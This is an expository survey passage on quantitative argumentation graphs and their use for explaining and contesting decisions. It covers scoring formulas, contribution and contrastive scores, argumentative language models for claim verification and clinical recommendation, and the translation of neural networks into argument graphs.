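A threshold also makes the verdict depend on when someone asks for it. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) follow a growing graph in which two arguments start above a threshold of 0.2, fall below it when a new argument is added, and rise above it again when another is added. A doctor who stopped the discussion after the first addition would get the opposite answer from one who waited for the second.

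### The same scores under another formula

The quadratic energy formula, from 2018, adds strengths instead of multiplying shortfalls. The program subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get z, then computes h = z²/(1 + z²). If z is positive, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)h. If z is negative, the final strength is v₀ − v₀h. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) writes both formulas with this last step. The formulas differ in how they combine the arguments and in how far a given difference between support and attack moves the base score, v₀.

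Those two differences can determine the outcome of a case. For example, an option might have a base score of 0.5, three supporters of 0.4 and one attacker of 0.8.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| support | 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| attack | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| difference | −0.016 | +0.4 |
| fraction moved | 0.016 | 0.16/1.16 ≈ 0.138 |
| final strength | 0.492 | about 0.569 |

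With a threshold of 0.5, one program rejects the option and the other accepts it. If each explained its decision by listing only the four arguments and their scores, the two explanations would be identical. As with Amgoud and Prade's decision principles, a full explanation has to name the rule for combining the arguments.

Neither formula is right for every case. Adding the three supporters in full may be reasonable if they are independent findings. If they are three wordings of one finding, both formulas count it more than once, and quadratic energy overcounts it more.

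*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) calls DF-QuAD and quadratic energy two of the most popular formulas and notes that only quadratic energy is strictly monotonic, meaning that a stronger set of attackers always produces a lower combined score. DF-QuAD lacks this property because a single attacker of strength 1 makes the combined attack 1, so a second attacker adds nothing.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) collect more cases of this kind in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. Under DF-QuAD, one supporter of strength 1 cancels any number of attackers of strength 1. Quadratic energy uses only the difference between the attackers' total strength and the supporters' total strength, so an option with a base score of 1 falls to 0.2 whether it has seven full-strength attackers and five full-strength supporters or two full-strength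 attackers and no supporters. A third formula, Euler-based, never lowers an argument below the square of its base score, so no number of attackers can push an option from 0.5 to below 0.25.

Alfano and colleagues propose adjusting the difference before the last step of quadratic energy. One version squares the difference, keeps its original sign and divides by the total strength of the arguments on both sides. The option with seven attackers and five supporters then ends at 0.9, because the debate is nearly even. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the scores mean. Someone who treats each attacker as a separate danger may not want a nearly even debate to restore an option almost to full strength.

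### How much each argument contributed

A doctor who sees that aspirin scored 0.55 may want to know which argument did the most. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare several ways of measuring this, including:

- **Removal:** delete the argument, recompute, and see how much the option's strength changes.
- **Shapley value:** average the argument's effect over every order in which the arguments could join the graph, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.
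- **Gradient:** measure how fast the option's strength changes as the argument's base score rises slightly.

For the patient with the stent, DF-QuAD gives these scores:

| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin makes clots less likely | +0.15 | +0.225 | +0.25 |
| recent stent | +0.10 | +0.175 | +0.20 |
| history of gastritis | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

All three methods rank the arguments in the same order, but the removal scores add up to −0.10, while aspirin rose by 0.05. When the program deletes one supporter, the other makes up part of the loss, so removal understates both. Shapley scores always add up to the actual change, but gradient scores need not, because they describe the effect of a small adjustment.

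Removal scores and gradients can miss the entire change in an option's strength. Suppose two objections, each of strength 1, take an option from 0.5 to 0. Under DF-QuAD, deleting either one leaves the option at 0 because of the other, so both objections have removal scores and gradients of zero. A program using either method would report that nothing contributed to the rejection. The Shapley value assigns −0.25 to each objection. Arguments can also be scored in groups, since deleting both objections at once restores the full 0.5. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) studies such scores and finds that they often account for a change that scores for single arguments miss. The same problem arose with clopidogrel, because its price and the patient's allergy were each enough to rule it out.

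The methods can also disagree about whether an argument helped or harmed. Kampik and colleagues show this with an abstract graph, which we can read as a medical example. A patient's old age supports one argument for aspirin, that clots are likely, and two against it, that the stomach may bleed and that aspirin may interact with other medicines. These three arguments have base scores of 0 and get all their strength from the argument about age. If that argument has score x, the combined support for aspirin is x and the combined attack is 1 − (1 − x)². Aspirin has a base score of 0.5, so its final score is 0.5 − 0.5x(1 − x).

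| Score of the argument about age | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final strength of aspirin | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

When the argument about age scores 0.8, its removal score is −0.08, because aspirin scores 0.42 with the argument and would score 0.5 without it. The gradient is +0.3, because the two objections are already near their maximum and a further increase mostly strengthens the supporting argument. Lowering the age argument's score from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce aspirin's score from 0.42 to 0.38, though a doctor who reads that age counted against aspirin might expect it to rise.

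Kampik and colleagues prove that this conflict has no general solution, because no score can always have the right sign for both deletion and small adjustments. None of their measures has every property they consider. Ganguly and colleagues find the same kind of reversal with two options. As one argument's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the argument first helps one option and hurts the other, then does the opposite. An explanation that includes a contribution score should therefore state what the score measures.

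### Why one option beat another

Contribution scores explain the strength of one option, but a doctor often wants to know why the program ranked one treatment above another. In September 2026, Yin, Potyka and colleagues extended the scores to such comparisons in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. They subtract an argument's contribution to the second option from its contribution to the first. A positive result means the argument favoured the first option.

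Their introductory example classifies an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Both features support *zebra*, but stripes count against *horse* and eating plants counts against *tiger*. With every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives *zebra* 0.875 and the other two 0.5 each. When each feature's contribution is measured by removing it, the contrastive score for *zebra* over *horse* is 0.125 − (−0.25) = 0.375 for stripes and 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125 for eating plants. So stripes explain why the answer is not *horse*. Eating plants supports *zebra* but slightly narrows its lead over *horse*, which gains more from that feature because it has no other supporter.

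Yin and colleagues prove that subtraction is the only way to combine the two contributions that meets three conditions. Swapping the options must reverse the sign of the score. An argument that affects only the first option must keep its ordinary score. And the scores must chain, so that the score for aspirin over doing nothing equals the score for aspirin over clopidogrel plus the score for clopidogrel over doing nothing. Chaining also reduces computation, because with 50 treatments a program can compute 49 comparisons for each argument and obtain the remaining 1,176 by addition.

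In a simplified medical example that no clinician has validated, five symptoms and test results affect the strength of three diagnoses, which in turn affect that of three competing treatments. Under quadratic energy, antiviral therapy ends with a strength of 0.356, antibiotics with 0.237, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, with 0.148. The program recommends the antiviral because it ranks highest, but it would have recommended nothing with a threshold of 0.5.

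Comparing the antiviral with antibiotics changes which arguments stand out. A positive PCR test is the strongest finding for the antiviral. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral's own score but strongly supports antibiotics, so it is the main finding against choosing the antiviral. Leaving out shared objections keeps the answer short but can hide a danger, such as a risk that both treatments pose to an asthmatic patient.

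Yin and colleagues also use contrasts to look for bias in a neural network, which they translate into a weighted graph with neurons as arguments. They trained the network on records of US defendants, labelled as low, medium or high risk of reoffending, after deliberately raising the labels of many African-American defendants. For one such defendant, changing only the race moved the prediction from medium to low. Yet race had the smallest of the eight gradient scores for *medium* (−0.0175), although it had the largest for *medium* rather than *low* (0.2764). One likely reason for the small score is that the altered labels pushed some people from low to medium and others from medium to high, so the effects on *medium* itself partly cancelled out.

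Across 141 similar cases, race's average rank among the eight inputs rose from 5.16 to 2.62. Since Yin and colleagues planted the bias and chose cases in which race changed the prediction, the result is evidence that contrasts can make a known bias easier to see. Someone searching for an unknown bias would not know which cases to pick. Yin and colleagues have not yet studied whether contrastive explanations help people understand a decision.

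### What would have to change

Someone who disagrees with a result may want to know what would change it more than what produced it. A counterfactual explanation for a weighted graph gives base scores that would bring an option to a chosen strength. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a chosen ranking of options. The user says which scores may change, and the program looks for new values that produce the ranking. The user can still ask for a particular strength by adding a dummy argument with that score and no links, then asking for a tie between it and the option.

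For the patient without a stent, aspirin ended at a strength of 0.45, and a doctor wants to know what would raise it to the threshold of 0.5. This kind of question rarely has a single answer.

| Change to the base scores | Total change |
|---|---|
| benefit against clots from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 |
| gastritis from 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| both to 0.65 | 0.1 |
| aspirin itself from 0.5 to about 0.556 | about 0.056 |

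The first three changes work equally well because aspirin reaches 0.5 whenever support equals attack. The doctor has set only one condition, and two scores can be changed to meet it. Kampik and colleagues prefer the smallest total change, but the three tie on that measure, and the fourth is smaller only because it raises aspirin's own score without giving a reason. To get an informative answer, the user has to exclude the options' own scores from those that may change.

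Excluding scores can also make the request impossible. Kampik and colleagues prove that no solution exists if the adjustable arguments have no path to the two options the user wants to reorder. If two options have exactly the same attackers and supporters, the user cannot reverse their order without changing the options' own scores.

Their experiments on randomly generated graphs show how much this matters. Each graph had four or five layers, with the options in the last layer, and the program searched for a complete ranking of three or eight options.

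| Scores that could change | Success with three options | Success with eight options |
|---|---|---|
| all arguments | 100% | 99–100% |
| middle layers only | 83–87% | 24–33% |
| first layer only | 0–3% | 0% |

The high figures in the first row are expected because the program can always put the options' own scores in the desired order and reduce everything else to zero. In many applications the first layer would hold the facts of the case, whose scores a patient or loan applicant could most easily dispute. Where the search failed on that layer, a solution may still have existed, because the search can also get stuck or run out of time.

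### Contesting a result

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start with the strength a user thinks an option should have, then look for changes to the link weights, instead of the base scores, that would produce it. Each attack or support link has a weight between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the attacker's or supporter's strength by this weight before applying the formula. Yin and colleagues describe a base score as prior belief in an argument, and a link's weight as its relevance to the discussion.

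The program can first check whether the target strength is possible. The option is weakest when the links from its direct supporters have a weight of 0, the links from its direct attackers have a weight of 1, and the other weights make those attackers as strong as possible. It is strongest when every support link has a weight of 1 and every attack link has a weight of 0. Yin and colleagues prove that, in a graph without loops, for every strength between these limits, some set of weights produces it.

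Their film-rating example shows why the check is needed. A user thinks a rating of 0.827 should be 0.3. The supporters in the graph are weak, so removing them makes little difference, and the only direct attacker has a strength of just 0.02. On the published figures, no choice of weights brings the rating below about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change the base scores or add a new objection.

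If the target is within range, the program searches for it in small steps. It raises each weight slightly to measure the effect on the option's strength, then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If it gets stuck, it starts again from different weights. The search always succeeded on randomly generated graphs, where the targets lay halfway between the two limits and so were always possible. The slowest group of graphs took 12.5 seconds on average. No users took part, and Yin and colleagues leave testing with real systems and people to future work.

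For the patient without a stent, the program could reach 0.5 by reducing the weight of the gastritis objection from 1 to about 0.86, since 0.7 × 0.86 is about 0.6. Lowering the objection's base score to 0.6 would have the same effect on aspirin, but it would mean that the doctor is less sure the patient had gastritis, and it would weaken every other argument that relies on the same history. Reducing the weight instead means that the history is certain but matters less to the choice of aspirin.

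Larger graphs have many more such combinations, and the search returns whichever one it reaches first. It adjusts every weight that has an effect, so the result may be a long list of small changes that nobody would defend individually. The doctor can shorten the list by holding the undisputed weights fixed, but choosing among the rest requires evidence from outside the graph. An examination showing that the patient's stomach has healed would justify giving less weight to the gastritis, but not raising the score for aspirin's effect on clots.

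## Language models that decide by argument

In every system described so far, people had to supply the arguments, or at least the rules or data behind them. The eye-clinic prototype had more than 3,000 rules for a single speciality. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can write an argument about almost any subject in seconds. It could also answer the question directly and give reasons, but those reasons might have as little to do with its answer as the allergy had with the choice of aspirin in the pharmacy example. A doctor who disagreed could only type an objection, with no guarantee that it would have the right effect.

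In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes and scores the arguments, and a fixed formula determines the decision.

### From a claim to a verdict

Argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, decide whether a claim is true. The program first asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim and, separately, one attacking it. The model can decline if there is no convincing argument. In a deeper version, the program then asks for an argument for and against each of these two, which makes seven statements including the claim.

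Next, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100% for its accuracy and for how well it supports or refutes its target. These ratings become the base scores of a weighted argument graph. Finally, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the program answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

The claim also needs a base score. The program can set it to a neutral 0.5 or prompt the model to rate its confidence in the claim. This choice matters more than the depth of the graph.

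One of the test claims is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral, an open model, output "false" both when prompted for a direct answer and when prompted to reason step by step. Used as an ArgLLM, it generated an argument for the claim, that the works were once controversial (score 0.85), and an argument against it, that precise historical records are lacking (0.70). The claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true".

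Under DF-QuAD, those numbers imply that the claim started at about 0.7, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.745. The arguments therefore raised the claim's strength by only about 0.05, and the verdict would have been "true" even without them. To overturn a claim, the combined attack must exceed the combined support by at least 0.29 if the claim starts at 0.7, and by at least 0.44 if it starts at 0.9.

### What the arguments add to accuracy

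Freedman and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical board exams. Averaging the published accuracies over the seven models gives:

| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct question | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
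| model's confidence in the claim | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| step-by-step reasoning | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two arguments | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, six arguments | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ArgLLM, confidence as start, two arguments | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| ArgLLM, confidence as start, six arguments | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with step-by-step reasoning. This is roughly true of the versions that start from the model's confidence, but they are also about as accurate as that confidence alone. When the verdict depends only on the arguments, accuracy is three to six points lower. An ArgLLM's explanation therefore shows the arguments used in the calculation, but much of the verdict can come from an unexplained starting score.

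The pattern was the same with a larger model. On the medical claims, GPT-4o scored 0.85 with both a direct question and step-by-step reasoning, 0.83 with the best ArgLLM version, and at most 0.76 from a neutral start.

In November 2026, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* reported a test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court or whether a reply changed the original poster's view. The model was 74.4% accurate when asked directly. ArgLLMs with a neutral start were 65.7% accurate with one layer of arguments and 64.6% accurate with two.

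The same paper introduces Qnt-Arg, a method designed for debates. The language model argues from each participant's perspective, and the program separately rates how sound each argument is and how much it bears on its target. The starting score comes from a second model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Qnt-Arg reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. With a neutral starting score, it reached 74.7%.

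Arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. The formula was also more accurate than the language model given the same arguments. DeepSeek's accuracy was 75.1% when it made the decision itself from the same graph, ratings and starting score.

### Correcting an argument

The main advantage of an ArgLLM over a direct answer is that a user can change one part of the reasoning and recompute the result. In one example, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. When a user lowered that score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

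Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the claim's strength in the direction opposite to the one expected. An argument counts as *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, so an objection to an objection is pro. Under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never weakens the claim, and doing the same with a *con* argument never strengthens it, though either change may have no effect. The proof covers only the direction of a change, not whether the change is justified. A user who lowers the score of a sound objection can still move the claim towards the wrong answer.

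*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a public web tool. Users can change a score with a slider, add their own arguments, and upload PDFs for the model to draw on. The tool handles only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and works only with OpenAI's models.

These corrections affect only the claim they were made for. If the same mistake comes up in another claim, the model writes a new set of arguments, and someone has to correct the mistake again.

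### Arguments from retrieved documents

An ArgLLM's arguments come from the model's memory, which may be wrong or out of date. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses passages from a document search as the arguments. The language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program drops the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Those links run in both directions and form loops, so the program applies quadratic energy repeatedly until the strengths settle.

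Every passage and the claim start with a score of 0.5. For the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance, a search might return two passages that support it, one that contradicts it and two that are irrelevant. The claim's score ends at 0.67, so the program accepts it. A user might know that the study behind one supporting passage is poor and that the contradicting study is good. If the user changes those passages' scores to 0.1 and 0.9, the claim's score drops to 0.46 and the program rejects it.

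Zhu and colleagues found large gains on health claims (PubHealth) and political claims (RAGuard). The later tests on DeepSeek used three other sets of claims and had the opposite result. All the figures below are for ten passages per claim.

| Claims | Model | Model without passages | Model with passages | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.838 | 0.670 | 0.898 |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.804 |
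| CONFACT | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.687 |
| AVeriTeC | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.623 |
| DeepFact-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.840 | 0.830 | 0.795 |

One likely reason is that ArgRAG was compared with a weaker baseline in the first two tests. GPT-4.1-mini did worse with the passages than without them, whereas the passages hardly affected DeepSeek on two sets and raised its score by ten points on the third. The claims and documents also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the model.

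The equal starting scores are another weakness. A clinical trial and a Reddit comment count the same until someone changes their scores, and passages that repeat one another also strengthen each other. Letting a model set the starting scores raised ArgRAG's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 0.623 to 0.658, still well below DeepSeek's own 0.780.

The same study tried using arguments only as advice to the language model. In that method, Qlt-Arg, a more credible passage attacks a less credible one that contradicts it. The language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of those that survive, and gives the answer. This raised accuracy on CONFACT from 0.782 to 0.803. But the language model makes the final decision, so the surviving passages may not be the reason for it.

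### Training the model through the formula

The models in these systems had no special training in scoring arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained one for the task in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. Their system can also return a third verdict, "uncertain", when the claim's final strength lies between one third and two thirds. The claim always starts at 0.5, and only the arguments can raise or lower its strength.

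The training relies on DF-QuAD being differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the claim's final score. If the verdict is wrong, the program can work out which base scores to raise or lower and adjust the scoring model accordingly. This requires only a label of true, false or uncertain for each training claim, so nobody has to score individual arguments. The 2026 system used 1,000 labelled claims. A separate process rewarded the model that writes the arguments when they led to the right verdict.

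On a balanced test of 750 claims, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an accuracy of 0.585 when it wrote and scored the arguments without further training. The best trained scorer raised this to 0.677. Training the same model to answer directly gave 0.659, and the difference between the two trained versions could be due to chance. On 1,746 real-world claims, where random guessing would average 0.333, the best argument-based version reached 0.471 and the best direct version 0.485. Training the argument writer helped much less than training the scorer.

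More accurate verdicts did not always come with better scores for individual arguments. The researchers gave the scorers sets of arguments that other language models had ranked from strongest to weakest. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with these rankings, the untrained model scored 0.878, while the scorer with the most accurate verdicts on the balanced test scored 0.709. Further training on rankings and paraphrases raised this to 0.921 but lowered accuracy on the balanced test to 0.584. Readers therefore have less reason to trust that a higher-scoring argument is a better one when the explanation comes from the more accurate system. The trade-off may not be inevitable, because the same further training gave an accuracy of 0.680 when quadratic energy replaced DF-QuAD.

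The system does not look up evidence, so its arguments can sound plausible and still be false. Freedman and colleagues warn that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict more credible.

### Guidelines as conditional arguments

None of these methods represents context explicitly. If the claim concerns a particular patient, the model has to consider the patient's facts while writing and scoring the arguments, and the graph does not record which facts made a difference. ArgEval, the system behind the brain-tumour graphs discussed earlier, uses explicit conditions on its arguments to connect them to the patient's facts. Dejl and colleagues have the language model write those arguments once, from published guidelines.

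Dejl and colleagues started with four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, divided into 67 passages. A language model found 179 treatments in them. The researchers kept the nine that were single treatments, had no more-specific variants and appeared in at least three of the guidelines.

For each treatment, the model reads the passages that mention it and writes arguments for and against, stating the circumstances in which each applies. It then gives the arguments base scores and translates the circumstances into conditions that a program can check, while building a list of the facts needed about each patient, such as age or whether surgeons can safely remove the tumour. In some versions, the model also receives a template, developed with a medical expert, that prompts it to consider contraindications, overall benefit and better alternatives.

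For each new patient, the language model reads the description and fills in the list of facts. Ordinary code then deletes the arguments that do not apply, along with everything beneath them, since an objection to a deleted argument has nothing left to attack. DF-QuAD then scores the remaining arguments.

One patient in the test is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. He scores 90 out of 100 on the Karnofsky scale of everyday functioning. The graph for surgery contains four arguments:

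| Argument | Base score | Applies if | For this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| for: removing the whole tumour improves survival | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe to remove, Karnofsky score of 70 or more | deleted |
| for: surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe to remove | deleted |
| against: a biopsy should replace unsafe surgery | 0.88 | vital brain area involved, or Karnofsky score below 50 | kept |
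| against: trials in older patients found no survival advantage over biopsy | 0.7 | grade 4 tumour, aged 65 or over | kept |

The combined attack is 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, and no support remains. The score for surgery therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02. If the same man's tumour were safe to remove and away from any vital area, both supporting arguments would apply and the first objection would not, so surgery would score 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.7) = 0.63.

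As in the decision graph, the result can depend on how the program treats missing facts. ArgEval writes its conditions in JSON Schema, a standard format for checking data. The published condition for the biopsy argument does not require either fact to be present, so a missing fact does not violate it. If the language model left out whether the tumour involved a vital area, the objection to surgery would stay in the graph. That is a cautious default for an objection, but a supporting argument with a condition written in the same way would stay too.

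### A test on 360 invented patients

To test ArgEval, Dejl and colleagues combined four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three results of a genetic test on the tumour and two sexes. This gave 360 invented patients and, with nine treatments each, 3,240 recommendations. They labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist reviewed and helped to develop. The test therefore measures agreement with those rules, not whether the recommendations would improve patients' outcomes.

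The experiments compared ArgEval with two methods that receive both the patient's description and the relevant guideline passages. One asks the language model directly for a score. The other adapts ArgLLMs to write new arguments for every patient and treatment. ArgEval had eight versions for each of two language models. The versions differed in the depth of the graph, the use of the template, and whether a treatment's starting score was 0.5 or came from the model.

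| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| direct question | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| best adapted ArgLLM | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| best ArgEval version | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| worst ArgEval version | 0.443 | 0.628 |

The figures are the share of scores that matched their labels. The best, 0.882, is only about 14 recommendations out of 3,240 above the better result from asking a model directly. It is also the best of 16 versions, picked after the results were in. Only two of the 16 did better than asking the same model directly.

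Of the settings, only the starting score had a consistent effect. In the deeper graphs, the template raised Qwen's match rate from 0.789 to 0.882 but lowered gpt-oss's from 0.849 to 0.701. A hospital that wanted to use ArgEval would therefore need its own labelled cases to choose a version. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the results vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

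Starting from the model's own score helped ArgLLMs but hurt ArgEval, where versions that did this averaged 0.655 and versions with a neutral starting score averaged 0.807. An ArgLLM rates the claim it has to decide, whereas ArgEval's model rates a treatment without any information about the patient. In ArgEval, a treatment that is good for most people therefore starts with an advantage even when it is unsuitable for the patient being treated.

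The scoring rule may also favour a neutral start. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. Dejl and colleagues made these bands overlap to reflect medical uncertainty. If the bands include their boundaries, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label, and a neutral start gives that score to any treatment with no applicable arguments. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the ranking of the treatments with the correct one. On that measure, where 1 is perfect, the best ArgEval version scored 0.977 and the same model asked directly scored 0.953, which is better evidence that the arguments helped.

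ArgEval's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. Asking the model directly means running it nine times per patient, once for each treatment, while ArgEval runs it only once per patient, to extract the facts. Every version of ArgEval generated less than half as much text as either direct method, even counting the text needed to build the graphs.

Both language models were small open models that use fewer than four billion parameters at a time. The tests on DeepSeek did not include ArgEval, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would write more reliable graphs or simply do better when asked directly.

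### One correction for many patients

All patients share the same graphs, so a correction for one patient can also change the recommendations for others. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability and tested it on a version of ArgEval with a moderate match rate of 0.801. For the 85-year-old man, this version gave both surgery and a long course of radiotherapy a score of 0.51. Neither is suitable for him, but both ranked just above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that is a possible treatment.

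The two mistakes had different causes. For radiotherapy, the graph already contained the right objection, that a shorter course is usually better for older patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. Dejl and colleagues lowered the supporters' scores from around 0.9 to 0.75 and raised the two attackers' scores from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.8 to 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, this lowers the treatment's score from about 0.515 to 0.4995. The change is small because the combined support and combined attack are both close to 1. One more supporting argument could push the score back above 0.5.

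For surgery, the arguments and their conditions were sound, but the language model had not inferred that surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus. Dejl and colleagues added this to the description of the relevant fact, and listed the thalamus and brainstem among the critical areas in the description of another. The program then deleted the two arguments for surgery, and surgery's score fell to 0.02.

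With both corrections, all nine treatments matched their labels for this patient. The match rate across all 360 patients rose from 0.801 to 0.878, slightly above the rate from asking the same model directly.

The gain is about 251 recommendations. The test has only three tumour locations, and the new descriptions name two of them, the thalamus and the brainstem, which together account for 240 patients. Each of these patients has one recommendation about surgery, so the new descriptions could explain most of the gain. Dejl and colleagues do not report the effect of each correction separately.

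They also chose the patient case, made the edits themselves and measured the result on the full set, including that patient. They report no separate test set. A stronger test would have doctors correct the graphs using some patients, then measure the effect on others whose tumours are in different places. It would also show how often a doctor's correction makes the recommendations worse for other patients, since mistaken edits affect them too. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

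## Whether the stated arguments produced the decision

ArgEval uses a formula to compute each recommendation from the arguments, so when a doctor changes an argument, the change enters the calculation. Other programs decide by another method and then translate the decision into arguments. Whether changing those arguments would change the decision depends on how good the translation is.

### Three links between arguments and decisions

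Čyras and colleagues distinguish three ways arguments can relate to a decision. The arguments can compute the decision, translate another model completely, or only approximate that model. Their survey includes a complete translation of PageRank, an algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them. Each page becomes an argument whose strength is its PageRank score. A page splits its influence among the pages it links to, so the graph can show that one page scores lower because a page that links to it also links elsewhere. The survey classifies another translation as approximate. It represents a recommender system that predicts ratings from the connections between items and their features, and it treats a connection as an attack or a support only if the connection meets certain formal conditions.

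Arguments can match every decision without being the reasons for it. In the pharmacy example, suppose the hospital orders each patient's drug in advance, following the medical rules exactly. The medical arguments would then match every recommendation, even though the system still chooses whichever drug is most plentiful. Detecting this would require a case where the medical rules and the stock favor different drugs. For example, someone could deliver the wrong drug and check which drug the system recommends.

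### Neural networks as argument graphs

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a fixed number called its bias, and applies a function to the total to get its own value. In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) showed that this calculation is also a way of evaluating a weighted argument graph.

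Each neuron becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. Potyka uses networks with the logistic function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

- An argument's base score is φ(b), where b is the neuron's bias.
- Its final strength is φ(b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ), where s₁ to sₙ are the strengths of its attackers and supporters and w₁ to wₙ are the weights of their links.

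For example, an argument with a bias of 0 has a base score of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 0.8 with a weight of 2, and an attacker of strength 0.5 with a weight of −1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the final strength is 0.75. Without the attack it would be 0.83.

The match holds for every neuron as well as the final output, so it can't be a coincidence like the one in the pharmacy example. Potyka also finds that this formula comes closer to satisfying the properties proposed for argument graphs than some formulas designed for those graphs.

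But the graph is hardly a better explanation than the network, and Potyka acknowledges that its size and density make it difficult to understand. A fully connected network with 30 inputs and 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each becomes a graph with more than 190,000 links. The graph may show that one hidden neuron supports another, but neither is a statement about the patient that a doctor could dispute.

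### What compression loses

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) shrinks the network before translating it into arguments. It groups neurons in the same hidden layer that have similar values across the data, then merges each group into one neuron. The smaller network translates exactly into arguments, but it only approximates the original network.

Suppose two neurons have values of 0.8 and 0.6, and their links to an output have weights of 2 and −1. The first supports the output and the second attacks it, and together they contribute 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Kim and Lee's (2025) procedure, in *ILLC*, would merge them into one neuron with a value of about 0.7 and a link of weight 2 − 1 = 1, which would contribute about 0.7. This changes the output a little, but it changes the explanation more, because the compressed graph has one supporter and no attacker.

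An explanation can thus be close to a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network works. *SpArX* therefore uses separate measures for the two, and a third for the size of the explanation:

- **Input-output unfaithfulness** is the squared difference between the original and compressed outputs, added up over all the cases in a dataset. A local version gives more weight to cases that resemble the one to be explained.
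- **Structural unfaithfulness** compares the value of each original hidden neuron with the value of the merged neuron that replaced it, again using squared differences.
- **Cognitive complexity** is the number of merged neurons in each hidden layer, multiplied together. This equals the number of routes from one input to one output.

A graph with three merged neurons in each of two hidden layers has nine routes from each input to each output, and one with thirty in each layer has 900. Merging fewer neurons usually makes the graph match the network more closely but makes it harder to read.

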